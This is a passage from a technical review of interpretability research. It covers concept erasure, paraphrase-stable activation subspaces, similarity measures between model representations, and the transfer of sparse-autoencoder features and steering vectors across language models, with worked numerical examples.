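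### Why beating LEACE means little here

In the table, LEACE has the same accuracy as the untouched activation on all eight models, so beating LEACE is no more impressive than beating the untouched activation.

In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues set out to remove a labelled concept, such as gender, so that no linear classifier can detect it. They proved that this happens exactly when every class has the same average activation. Among all the linear edits that achieve it, LEACE makes the smallest:

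r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − x̄)

Here x̄ is the average activation, W rescales the activations to have equal spread in every direction, Π projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Suppose two equally common classes have average activations (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the two entries of the activations are uncorrelated and have equal spread. LEACE then sets the first entry of every activation to 2 and leaves the second unchanged.

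Grant and Wang used LEACE to erase the distinction between paraphrases and non-paraphrases. A two-class concept takes up one direction, so LEACE removed one dimension out of hundreds or thousands and preserved the rest, as it is designed to do. LEACE has no mechanism for concentrating facts into a small subspace.

They also compared subspaces of equal size by taking the 20 leading PCA axes after LEACE, and the stable subspace scored 48 points higher on average. But erasing one direction hardly changes the leading axes, so this is effectively a comparison with ordinary PCA, which does badly at this task with or without LEACE.

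### Removing the variable directions

Grant and Wang ranked the entries of the activation by how much they changed between paraphrases. To measure how much the most variable entries influence what the model writes, they set those entries to zero at one layer and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of control entries. In nine models with 124 million to 13 billion parameters, zeroing the most variable entries had 5.6 to 26.5 times the effect of zeroing the controls.

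The controls were the remaining entries whose variability was closest to the average of the most variable group. Every remaining entry varies less than those in that group, so the controls must be roughly the next most variable entries. Their total variability was only 13–53% of the group's, so part of the effect comes from removing more variation than the controls do, as Grant and Wang acknowledge.

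The ratios can't be used to rank the models. For four models, the experiment zeroed 64 entries at a middle layer and measured the change in the next-token scores. For the other five, it zeroed 20 entries and measured the change in the final activation, and the published ratio is the highest of the ratios at three depths.

A more direct experiment removed the 20 variable directions. In a typical layer, this changed the next-token probabilities 18 to 398 times as much as removing 20 random directions did. It also reduced the share of factual prompts completed correctly, from 46.7% to zero in Mistral and from 47.3% to 4.7% in Llama 2 7B. Removing random subspaces instead left Mistral at 47.0%. These random subspaces were meant to match the variable one, but the models' activations still varied 2.5 to 6.6 times as much along the variable directions.

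These results don't support a neat division into content and style. Removing the variable directions eliminated the facts. In eight of the nine models, removing the stable directions typically changed the output less than removing random ones. In a related test on Mistral, removing the variable directions raised the share of repetitive text from 0.18 to 0.90, so the model probably needs them to write coherently. Researchers can easily read the facts in the stable subspace, but the model may not rely on them to answer.

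### Stacking layers

Separate pairs form no loops within a single layer. With a second layer, each pair forms one of the squares that Grant and Wang use to compare models, with horizontal edges between paraphrases and vertical edges between layers. For N pairs and L layers, the grid of squares has 2NL nodes, NL + 2N(L − 1) edges and N(L − 1) independent loops, so 30 pairs and two layers give 30 loops.

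Let a and b be paraphrases, with coordinates yₐ and y_b in the lower layer and zₐ and z_b in the upper one. The horizontal edges have the values y_b − yₐ and z_b − zₐ. For the vertical edges, a Procrustes fit finds the rotation R that best maps all the lower coordinates onto the upper ones. After centring, the value for sentence a is zₐ − Ryₐ, the part of the upper activation that R does not predict.

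Some patterns of edge values are differences between values at the nodes, and these always cancel around a loop. The harmonic part is what remains after removing such patterns, and the harmonic mass is its share of the total:

harmonic mass = ‖harmonic part‖² / ‖all edge values‖²

Random edge values on a two-layer grid would give 0.25 on average. The table shows the mass for 30 news paraphrase pairs with eight coordinates per layer. The second column measures resistance to steering as the percentage of CounterFact prompts for which the output still contains the right answer after a random vector with 30% of the activation's length is added.

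| Model | Facts preserved (%) | Mass, 2 layers | Mass, 4 layers | Mass, 8 layers | Mass, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 39.4 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.3 | 0.0001 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| Phi-2 | 27.5 | 0.033 | 0.126 | 0.109 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 | 9.1 | 0.036 | 0.107 | 0.083 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.2 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.047 | 0.028 |

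Grant and Wang interpret a high mass as a sign that moving up a layer and switching to a paraphrase give different results in different orders. However, adding up the edge values around one square gives

(y_b − yₐ) + (z_b − Ry_b) − (z_b − zₐ) − (zₐ − Ryₐ) = (I − R)(y_b − yₐ)

The upper-layer activations all cancel, so the sum depends only on the paraphrases' difference in the lower layer and on how far R is from the identity. Grant and Wang note that only this term can contribute, and that they calculate the mass in PCA coordinates. But R depends on the arbitrary orientation PCA gives its axes in each layer.

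Suppose a layer leaves the activations unchanged, but PCA gives the second axis the opposite sign in the upper layer. If two paraphrases differ by (2, 1) in the lower layer, they differ by (2, −1) in the upper one. R flips the second axis and predicts the upper activations perfectly, so the vertical edges are 0. The sum around the square is still (0, 2), and the harmonic mass is 0.1, which is higher than any two-layer value in the table and would be 0 without the flip.

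Rotating the axes of each layer in turn could make every R the identity, and the mass would then be 0 in every model. The mass therefore measures how PCA axes change between layers, not whether the order of the two moves matters. The same gap between low and high models appeared with 64 and 128 coordinates, but that check doesn't vary the orientation of the axes.

### Does harmonic mass predict fragility?

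With two layers, the rank correlation between harmonic mass and fragility is 0.90 (one-sided p = 0.014). The three models with the least harmonic mass are also the three that preserve the most facts. This empirical pattern could be useful even if harmonic mass doesn't measure what it was meant to.

Six models are very few, though, and the pattern weakens with more layers. The correlation calculated from the table is 0.77 for four or eight layers and 0.60 for 16, where only five models have a value. Llama 2 13B would be a natural seventh model to test, since Grant and Wang report its resistance to steering (32.1%) but not its harmonic mass.

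The fragility measure also depends on both how well a model's recall withstands the intervention and how many facts the model could recall before it. In the recall test, GPT-2 recalled only 15% of the facts before any intervention, so its score of 9.1% may be low mainly because it started with so few. Llama 2 7B recalled 47.3% beforehand and preserved 4.2%, which is much clearer evidence of fragility.

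Grant and Wang also tried using the variable directions to change a model's style, because ordinary steering vectors often fail. On Llama 2 7B, their best version preserved 31.0% of facts, compared with 4.2% for random vectors. On Mistral, the best version and random vectors were statistically tied, and on Llama 3 8B, the version they tested did worse than random. The test counts any change in the output as a change of style, so it can't show whether the text moved towards the intended style.

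### Changes since the ICLR workshop

An earlier version of the paper appeared at an ICLR 2026 workshop. It covered five models and had no layer grids or harmonic mass. The October 2026 version added both, along with four more models and the retrieval test on held-out facts.

The earlier retrieval results were less favourable. With 200 facts as candidates, Grant and Wang found that 20 stable directions gave 60–68% accuracy. These directions matched the whole activation on GPT-2 but did much worse than it on the four larger models. On Mistral, the stable directions scored 68.0%, random directions 69.8% and the whole activation 97.5%. The comparison with LEACE covered only GPT-2.

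In the workshop paper, the ablation ratios ranged from 3.5 for Mistral to 26.5. Mistral's ratio rose to 19.7 in the October paper, which used a different procedure for that model. The other four models have the same ratios and confidence intervals in both versions, but the workshop paper describes controls with the same total variance and an effect on output probabilities, while the October paper describes controls with much less total variability and an effect on raw output scores. The later description is presumably a correction, and it makes the same numbers weaker evidence.

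### Two meanings of "global"

Grant and Wang call information globally consistent if rephrasing leaves it unchanged. Javidnia calls a feature global if its local directions return to where they started when followed around loops of charts. Rephrasing a sentence tests whether the amount of a feature stays the same along a fixed direction, while following a loop tests whether the direction itself stays the same across contexts.

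A feature can pass either test and fail the other. Grammatical voice is not stable, because rephrasing can turn an active sentence into a passive one, but its direction could be the same in every chart. The country a sentence is about should survive rephrasing, but its direction might differ between charts and be rotated after it is carried around a loop.

Using a single matrix L for all sentences also assumes the global account. Suppose rephrasing shifts the activations of film reviews by (2, 0) and those of code comments by (0, 2). Each kind of text has a direction in which rephrasing changes nothing. But for the two together, L has 2 in both diagonal positions and 0 elsewhere, so every direction varies equally and the method finds nothing stable. This could explain the poor transfer from news to CounterFact facts.

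Researchers could combine the two ideas by finding a stable subspace in each chart and checking whether the transports carry it into the next chart's stable subspace. In the closest existing experiment, Grant and Wang calculated the loop measure with separate axes for each sentence, and shuffling the paraphrases made no significant difference.

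## Do different models arrange meanings in the same way?

Two models can place the same words or texts near one another even if their representations have no direction in common. Most studies find that an input has some of the same neighbours in different models, but that the distances between inputs match less well. Researchers dispute whether either kind of similarity increases as models improve.

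### Comparing spaces of different widths

Since activations of different widths have no common axes, researchers run the same n inputs through both models and make an n-by-n table for each, recording how it places the inputs relative to one another. There are three common ways to compare the tables:

- **Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings.
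- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** subtracts each model's average activation, fills its table with dot products, and takes the cosine similarity between the two tables, treating each as one long vector.
- **Mutual nearest neighbours** lists the k inputs closest to each input in both models, then averages the fraction that the two lists share.

RSA and CKA use every pair of inputs, so they are global measures. Neighbour overlap is local, and it ignores how far away the neighbours are.

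Suppose model A places five words on a line and model B places them in a plane:

| Word | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest word in A | Nearest word in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| violin | 0 | (0, 0) | cello | cello |
| cello | 1 | (2, 0) | violin | violin |
| piano | 3 | (12, 0) | cello | cello |
| dog | 11 | (0, 3) | cat | cat |
| cat | 15 | (0, 4) | dog | dog |

With k = 1, the neighbour overlap is 1, the maximum, but the distances are quite different. Cello is 2 from piano in model A and 10 in model B, while violin is 11 from dog in A and 3 in B. RSA gives 0.19 and CKA gives 0.24.

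### Token embeddings within one family

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared language models using token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before its first layer. They studied four sizes of GPT-2, five Llama 3 models and three sizes of Gemma 2. They compared models only within a family, whose members share a tokenizer and so split text into the same tokens.

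One study took the same 20,000 tokens in each model, computed the cosine similarity of every pair, and correlated the resulting tables between models. Most correlations were high. Those between a Llama 3 model and its instruction-tuned version were close to 1, which is unsurprising because instruction tuning starts from the trained model.

Gemma 2 was an exception, with low correlations between its sizes. The larger Llama 3 models (8B, 11B and 70B) were a partial exception. They have "untied" embeddings, meaning they use one set of vectors to represent input tokens and another to score possible next tokens, while many models use the same set for both. Their output vectors matched those of the other Llama models well, but their input vectors did not. Lee and colleagues do not explain either exception.

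They also compared neighbourhoods by rebuilding each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, with weights that add up to 1. For example, a token halfway between two neighbours could have a weight of 0.5 for each. Rotating, rescaling or shifting the whole space leaves the weights unchanged. Most tokens had very similar weights in different models of a family. Some had a similarity of 0, perhaps because they hardly occurred in training and kept their random starting vectors.

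The weights were also similar for Gemma 2 and for the Llama 3 input vectors, where the full tables had disagreed. *LLaCO* (2026) may explain why. In the input embeddings of eight recent models, including Llama 3.1 8B, about 95% to 99.9% of token pairs had a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, but the average cosine between a token and its closest match was 0.23 to 0.49. A correlation over all pairs therefore depends heavily on small differences between unrelated tokens, whereas the neighbour weights use only the few close tokens.

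Third, Lee and colleagues compared intrinsic dimension, the number of axes needed to describe the area around a token. They ran PCA on each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the axes needed to explain 95% of the variance. Across 500 tokens, the counts correlated well between models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but not in Gemma 2.

The random baselines make it doubtful that the counts are evidence of embeddings lying on a lower-dimensional manifold, as they claim. In GPT-2 medium, the published examples range from 508 axes for "56" to 635 for the fragment "oit", and random points give 611. The ranking of tokens by count is more informative, since tokens with low counts tended to have neighbours with related meanings, such as other car makers for "Nissan".

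Lee and colleagues also used the similarity between output vectors to transfer steering vectors between models in the same family. Their comparisons don't show whether models from different companies arrange meanings in the same way, and models in one family probably share much of their training data.

### Layers of different language models

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares 24 open language models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through each model and represented each text by the activation of its last token. For every pair of layers in every pair of models, they measured how many of a text's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both layers.

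For a text advertising a series on ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had seven of ten neighbours in common. Two random lists of ten would share about 0.05 on average. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but Llama's own lists at layers 10 and 30 had none in common. The arrangement changes as a model processes the text, and it seems to change in similar ways in both models.

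In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths shared more neighbours than other layers did. The largest p-value was 0.005, in a test that allowed for the similarity of adjacent layers. The match in depth is only approximate, since layer 10 is 31% of the way through Llama and layer 20 is 48% of the way through Gemma. Still, it is a good reason to compare models by relative depth instead of layer number, which Javidnia's census of semantic sections did not do.

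Shared neighbours don't always reflect shared meaning. Many of the ice-climbing text's neighbours at the earlier layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Wolfram and Schein found no such superficial link at the later layers, though there may be one. They also gave one model English book passages and the other German translations. The neighbours overlapped less, and the layers that matched best were in the middle. Translation removes most of the shared wording, so this is better evidence of similarity in how the models arrange meanings, but the similarity was weak.

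The results also depend on the kind of text. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B had similar neighbours at every depth for web text, but much less similar ones in later layers for prompts that gave instructions.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if they have different training data and objectives, because they converge on the same statistical model of reality. The main evidence came from giving images to vision models and the captions to language models. The neighbour overlap between the two kinds of model increased with the language model's performance.

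Sources differ on how widely this trend held. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) found a link between performance and similarity only in neighbour overlap. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found the same upward trend in CKA, but argue that much of it comes from how researchers calculate the scores.

### Why larger models get higher scores

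CKA can be high for two models that have nothing in common. Random vectors in a space with very many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so each model's similarity table has large entries on the diagonal, where an input is compared with itself, and small ones elsewhere. CKA is high because it compares these tables, and any two with this pattern look alike.

The chance level is the average score after shuffling which input in one model goes with which input in the other. Gröger and colleagues show that for CKA it grows roughly as d/n, where d is the width and n the number of inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula:

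chance level of CKA = √(r_A · r_B) / (n − 1)

Here r is the effective number of dimensions of a model's activations. It is the square of their total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along their PCA axes. For example, r is 3 if the activations vary equally along three axes and not at all along the others.

In the five-word example, r is 1 for model A and about 1.2 for model B, so the chance level is 0.27. The actual CKA of 0.24 is below this level, so it is no evidence of agreement.

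For random vectors that vary equally in every direction, the formula gives about d/(n + d). With n = 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for a width of d = 1,024 and 0.8 for d = 4,096. Real activations vary much more along some axes than others, so their chance levels are lower but can still rise with width.

Width also inflates the score when two models share some structure. In an example from Gröger and colleagues, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed, even though the true CKA can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

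The chance level for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, whatever the width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01. The chance level for RSA stays near zero because RSA leaves out the diagonal and correlates rankings.

The number of layers also affects the score. Researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so they often compare all of them and report the highest score. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 give 768 pairs. If the models were unrelated and the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would typically be about three standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers are similar, which reduces the effect, but deeper models still have more chances to get a high score.

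### Calibrating with shuffled inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a null control:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle in all its layers, and find the maximum again.
3. Repeat this several hundred times, and set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled maxima exceed.
4. Replace the original maximum s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if s is below the threshold.

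Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.51 with a threshold of 0.44. Both calibrated scores are 0.125, so the apparent improvement disappears.

This analysis covered all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models and used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability. The row for Procrustes, a score of how well a rotation aligns the two spaces, covers fewer models.

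| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, unbiased version | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis is that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not on a shared global arrangement. Pairing video models with language models gave a similar result.

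The calibrated correlations for CKA and Procrustes are much lower but not zero. All 204 pairs were also significantly more similar than chance on both global and local measures. Calibration therefore removes much of the growth in global similarity, but it does not remove the similarity itself.

The researchers also concluded that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are, because a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs found no significant agreement for most pairs of models. However, the raw scores were near 1, which suggests that almost no two inputs were close enough to count. The two similarity tables being compared would then contain little but their diagonals, where each input is compared with itself, and the test could hardly detect agreement about distances even if there were some.

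### Separating scale from distance

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The difference between their results could come from either property. They therefore used four measures:

| | Which inputs are linked | Which inputs are linked, and how far apart they are |
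|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Shared nearest neighbours | Shared neighbours, weighted by agreement in distance |
| **Global** | Shared links in a spanning tree | Shared tree links, weighted by agreement in distance |

Their tree is the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Building it means going through the possible links from shortest to longest and keeping each one that joins two groups not yet connected. In the five-word example, both models' trees link violin to cello, cello to piano, and dog to cat. To connect the animals to the instruments, model A's tree links dog to piano, and model B's links dog to violin. The trees share three of their four links, an overlap of 0.75.

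For the distance-aware measures, each shared link has the weight

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two models after rescaling. In this formula τ sets how closely the lengths must agree. If they differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01.

You et al. used the same kinds of vision and language models and the same calibration. Both measures that ignore distance increased with model size. The next table shows the results when distances also had to agree. The last two columns give the average rank correlation between language model size and score within each family.

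| τ | Local score kept | Global score kept | Size correlation, local | Size correlation, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% | 0.913 | 0.770 |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 0.376 | 0.388 |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.269 | 0.353 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.293 | 0.128 |

They conclude that relations between inputs converge at both scales, while distances converge much less. In 143 pairings of video and language models, requiring stricter agreement on distances again lowered both scores and flattened the trend with model size.

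A stricter rule always lowers the scores, so their fall alone is not evidence for this. A typical mismatch of about 17% would produce the 85.6% kept at τ = 1. Distances in high-dimensional spaces often fall within a narrow range, so a mismatch of that size could be enough to blur the difference between near and far.

The weaker correlation with model size is better evidence, especially at τ = 0.1, where many shared links still count. At τ = 0.0001, only links whose lengths agree almost exactly have much weight, so noise could hide a real trend. The result also depends on which model's size varies. When it was the vision model's, the correlations at τ = 0.1 were still 0.707 locally and 0.722 globally.

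### Do trees measure global structure?

Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. When the procedure reaches an input's shortest link, that input has no other links yet, so the new link always joins two separate groups. These nearest-neighbour links make up at least half of any tree.

Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared in their pairs of vision and language models. The other shared links exceeded their chance level but had no established trend with model size. Tree overlap is therefore mostly a second measure of local agreement, which helps explain why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.968 between tree overlap and neighbour overlap. In the five-word example, all three shared links join nearest neighbours, and the trees disagree on the only link between instruments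 and animals.

The evidence that global relations converge is therefore weak, but Shi and colleagues also question the evidence against global convergence, because calibrating the highest score can subtract too much. For example, the best score might be 0.5, from a pair of layers with a chance level of 0.1, while another pair has a chance level of 0.4. The highest shuffled score will then be around 0.4, giving a calibrated score of about 0.17, whereas calibrating the best pair alone would give about 0.44. This overcorrection can reverse a real trend if the highest chance level rises with model size. For the original LLaMA models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead used a fixed layer, either halfway through each model or at the end, the trend kept its sign after calibration.

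This explanation doesn't cover the unbiased version of CKA, whose chance level is zero at every pair of layers. By their formula, shuffling 1,024 inputs should typically give scores about 0.001 above or below zero, so calibration should barely change the results. Yet Gröger and colleagues reported a fall from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. The question of global convergence remains open until someone explains that fall.

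Even neighbour overlap depends on how many inputs and neighbours the test uses. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs but only the closest 0.001% of a million. Koepke and colleagues found in 2026 that the overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger collections unless k, the number of neighbours, grows in proportion. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the same k covering shorter distances in a larger collection. In the five-word example, going from one neighbour to two lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.6, and chance alone would give 0.5 for two neighbours.

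### Pairs of language models and shared charts

The calibrated results from Gröger, You and their colleagues all compare a language model with a vision or video model, so they don't show whether two language models converge as they grow. The evidence on pairs of language models comes from Lee and colleagues, who compared models within families, and Wolfram and Schein, who compared them across families. Neither study calibrated its scores, but calibration matters less for their measures. Wolfram and Schein measured neighbour overlap, which has a chance level of only 0.5%, and Lee and colleagues correlated tables of cosines, which is close to RSA.

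An atlas starts by clustering nearby activations, so if Llama and Gemma place the same words near one another, their charts should cover similar sets of words. Researchers comparing the models' semantic sections could then pair the charts before comparing anything inside them. Wolfram and Schein's results make this plausible at matching depths, although they used one activation per text and an atlas uses activations from many tokens. Pairing charts would not show which directions match, because rotating all the activations in a chart about its centre doesn't change which words are neighbours within it.

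## Can a direction found in one model be found in another?

Researchers test whether two models share a direction in two ways. One is to find features separately in each model and try to match them. This can miss shared features if the search finds different ones in each model. The other is to take a direction from one model, convert it with a fitted map and check whether it works in the other model. This can succeed just because the map is flexible enough to create the agreement.

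### Pairing features by when they are active

Cosine similarity is undefined for directions from models of different widths, but SAE features can still be compared by their coefficients on the same tokens. Suppose a feature in model A has coefficients 0, 2, 0 and 4 on four tokens, and a feature in model B has 0, 1, 0 and 2 on the same four. These coefficients correlate perfectly, so the two features probably respond to the same thing.

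Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, built a matching test on this idea:

1. Run the same text through both models and record every feature's coefficients.
2. Pair each feature in one SAE with the most strongly correlated feature in the other.
3. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several features have the same partner.
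4. Check whether the paired directions have a similar arrangement in the two spaces.

For the last step, they used RSA, which compares distances, and singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA keeps the main axes of each set of directions and finds combinations of those axes that correlate across the pairs. It ignores stretching along the axes, so a high score is easier to get with SVCCA than with RSA.

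Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was only 0.195, compared with almost exactly 0 for random pairs. The arrangements in the two layers are clearly related, but their distances agree weakly.

Some groups of features matched better than others. Between two small Pythia models, SVCCA similarity was 0.83 for 24 features about emotions (0.15 for shuffled pairs) and 0.59 for 228 features about time (0.05 for shuffled pairs). Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, the match for features about countries was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

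A few wrong pairs among hundreds would hardly change these scores, so they support the pairing as a whole rather than any particular pair. They also cover only a minority of features, because the filters typically kept about 20% of pairs. The method needs models that split text into the same tokens, so Lan and colleagues compared models only within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families.

A control experiment used SAEs trained on a Pythia model with randomised weights. These SAEs had little similarity to SAEs from the trained model, which suggests that text statistics alone don't produce the match. But the control SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public Pythia SAEs, and SAEs trained on so few tokens matched poorly even when both models were trained.

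### Different seeds find different features

The random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights affects which features it finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They found the best one-to-one matching between the two SAEs' features, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

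The SAEs shared only 42% of their features in Pythia 160M, where each had about 33,000, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each had about 131,000. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear interpretations, so they weren't all noise. Larger dictionaries matched less well, and longer training improved the match. SAEs with an older kind of sparsity penalty were also more consistent.

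A mismatch between two models' SAE dictionaries doesn't necessarily mean that the models represent different features, because each SAE may miss some of them. Suppose two models represent exactly the same 100 features, and each SAE finds a random 60 of them. On average, 36 features will be in both dictionaries, and the other 24 in each will wrongly seem to belong to one model only.

A mismatch between two models' SAEs is informative only if it exceeds the mismatch between SAEs trained on one model with different seeds, measured by the same rule. That baseline varies widely. Lan and colleagues compared SAEs trained with two seeds on the same layer and found an average SVCCA similarity of 0.376 for Pythia 70M and 0.94 for a one-layer model trained on children's stories.

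Starting SAEs from the same seed can make them match more closely than they otherwise would. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. Matches between SAEs on neighbouring layers may partly reflect this.

Features that fail to match individually may still span the same space. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Most features recurred either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. Those that rarely recurred were active less often, responded more to word fragments and punctuation, and contributed less to reconstructing activations.

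The unstable features from one seed occupied much the same subspace as those from another, so the SAEs may have learned different axes for the same subspace. But the effective size of this subspace is 59–65% of the model's dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of an unrelated direction, so part of the overlap is due to chance.

### One dictionary for two models

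A crosscoder avoids matching two dictionaries by learning one for both models. Each feature has a single amount z but two directions, one per model:

x_A ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢᴬ and x_B ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢᴮ

If the feature "violin" has an amount of 2 on a token, it adds twice its A direction to the first model's activation and twice its B direction to the second's. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors together. A feature useful to both models reduces both errors, so the method favours shared features.

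*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applied this method to models from different families, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. These models split text differently, so the researchers first aligned their tokens. To counter the bias towards shared features, they reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and prevented those features from contributing to the other model.

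The reserved features included one for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in Qwen. Steering with each feature changed its own model's answers in the expected way but had almost no effect on the other model.

They also fitted a separate linear map between the two models and tried to use it to transfer the reserved features. A feature counted as highly exclusive if a language model judged that its transferred version had a very different effect. But the map minimises average error, so it may be inaccurate for rare features, and this inaccuracy could cause a transfer to fail.

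The crosscoder's results also varied with the seed. In three runs, it found the party-alignment feature every time and the American exceptionalism feature twice. Most of the features it labelled exclusive did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken add that a direction can be exclusive to one model without the concept being exclusive to it. Llama may well represent party alignment in some other way.

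The shared features are the more direct evidence that directions correspond across families. To test them, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a Llama steering vector for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), found the shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it, and averaged those features' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic too. The Llama vector came from a different method, and its highest cosine similarity with any Llama direction in the dictionary was 0.38, so the crosscoder had not already learned it as a feature. They illustrate the effect with sample replies, which are weaker evidence than a success rate compared against random vectors.

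### Emb2Emb

The simplest way to carry a direction is to fit a linear map on items that both models have. Lee and colleagues, who found similar token vectors within model families, used the tokens themselves. Their method, Emb2Emb, has three steps:

1. Sample 100,000 tokens and take each token's output vector from both models.
2. Find the matrix A that minimises Σ ‖Auᵢ − vᵢ‖², where uᵢ and vᵢ are token i's output vectors in the source and target models.
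3. Multiply a steering vector s from the source model by A, and add αAs to the target's activations, where α sets the strength.

Suppose "yes" and "no" have the output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the source model, and (0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1) in the target. The source direction from "no" to "yes" is (1, −1), and A maps it to (−1, 2, −1), the direction from "no" to "yes" in the target.

Lee and colleagues transferred steering vectors for seven behaviours, such as refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, from Llama 3 1B and 3B to the 8B model. They measured how likely the model was to choose the answer that displays the behaviour. In most cases, the transferred vector had a similar effect to the 8B model's own vector as the steering strength varied. They also subtracted toxicity vectors in GPT-2 while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. Vectors transferred between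 the four GPT-2 sizes usually worked about as well as the target model's own.

The map can't have fitted these results by chance. When the source is the 3B model, the map has 3,072 unknowns per target coordinate and was fitted on 100,000 tokens, without using any steering vectors or activations. However, Lee and colleagues compared the carried vectors only with the target's own vectors and with no steering, so it isn't clear how well other directions carried by the same map would have worked.

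The method may also work best for directions tied to particular words. Adding a token's output vector to the final activation makes that token more likely, and vectors added at earlier layers also reach the final activation through the residual stream. For example, the reverse of the 3B model's vector for short-sighted choices is close to "wait" and "delay", and the version carried over from the 8B model is close to "Wait" and "waiting".

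Some of the same researchers later used Emb2Emb on a reasoning model in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5 3B to combine given numbers into a target number, and fitted a probe for whether an attempt had succeeded. They then transferred the probe to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and used it to locate weights involved in checking answers.

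In the larger model, the carried probe led to weights that promote words similar to those promoted by the weights found in the small model. It also helped select 351 attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens. Disabling these heads made the model reject correct answers, though it usually corrected itself soon afterwards. This disrupted checking more than disabling 552 heads chosen without the probe, which is modest evidence that the carried direction pointed to relevant parts of the model.

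### Other transfers within a family

Directions may transfer between closely related models without a map. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) exchanges steering vectors for mathematical reasoning between versions of the same model, such as Qwen2.5 7B and its instruction-tuned and mathematical variants. Most transfers improved performance. Because no map was used, the agreement can't be an artifact of one. But the models started from the same weights, so their directions had a common origin.

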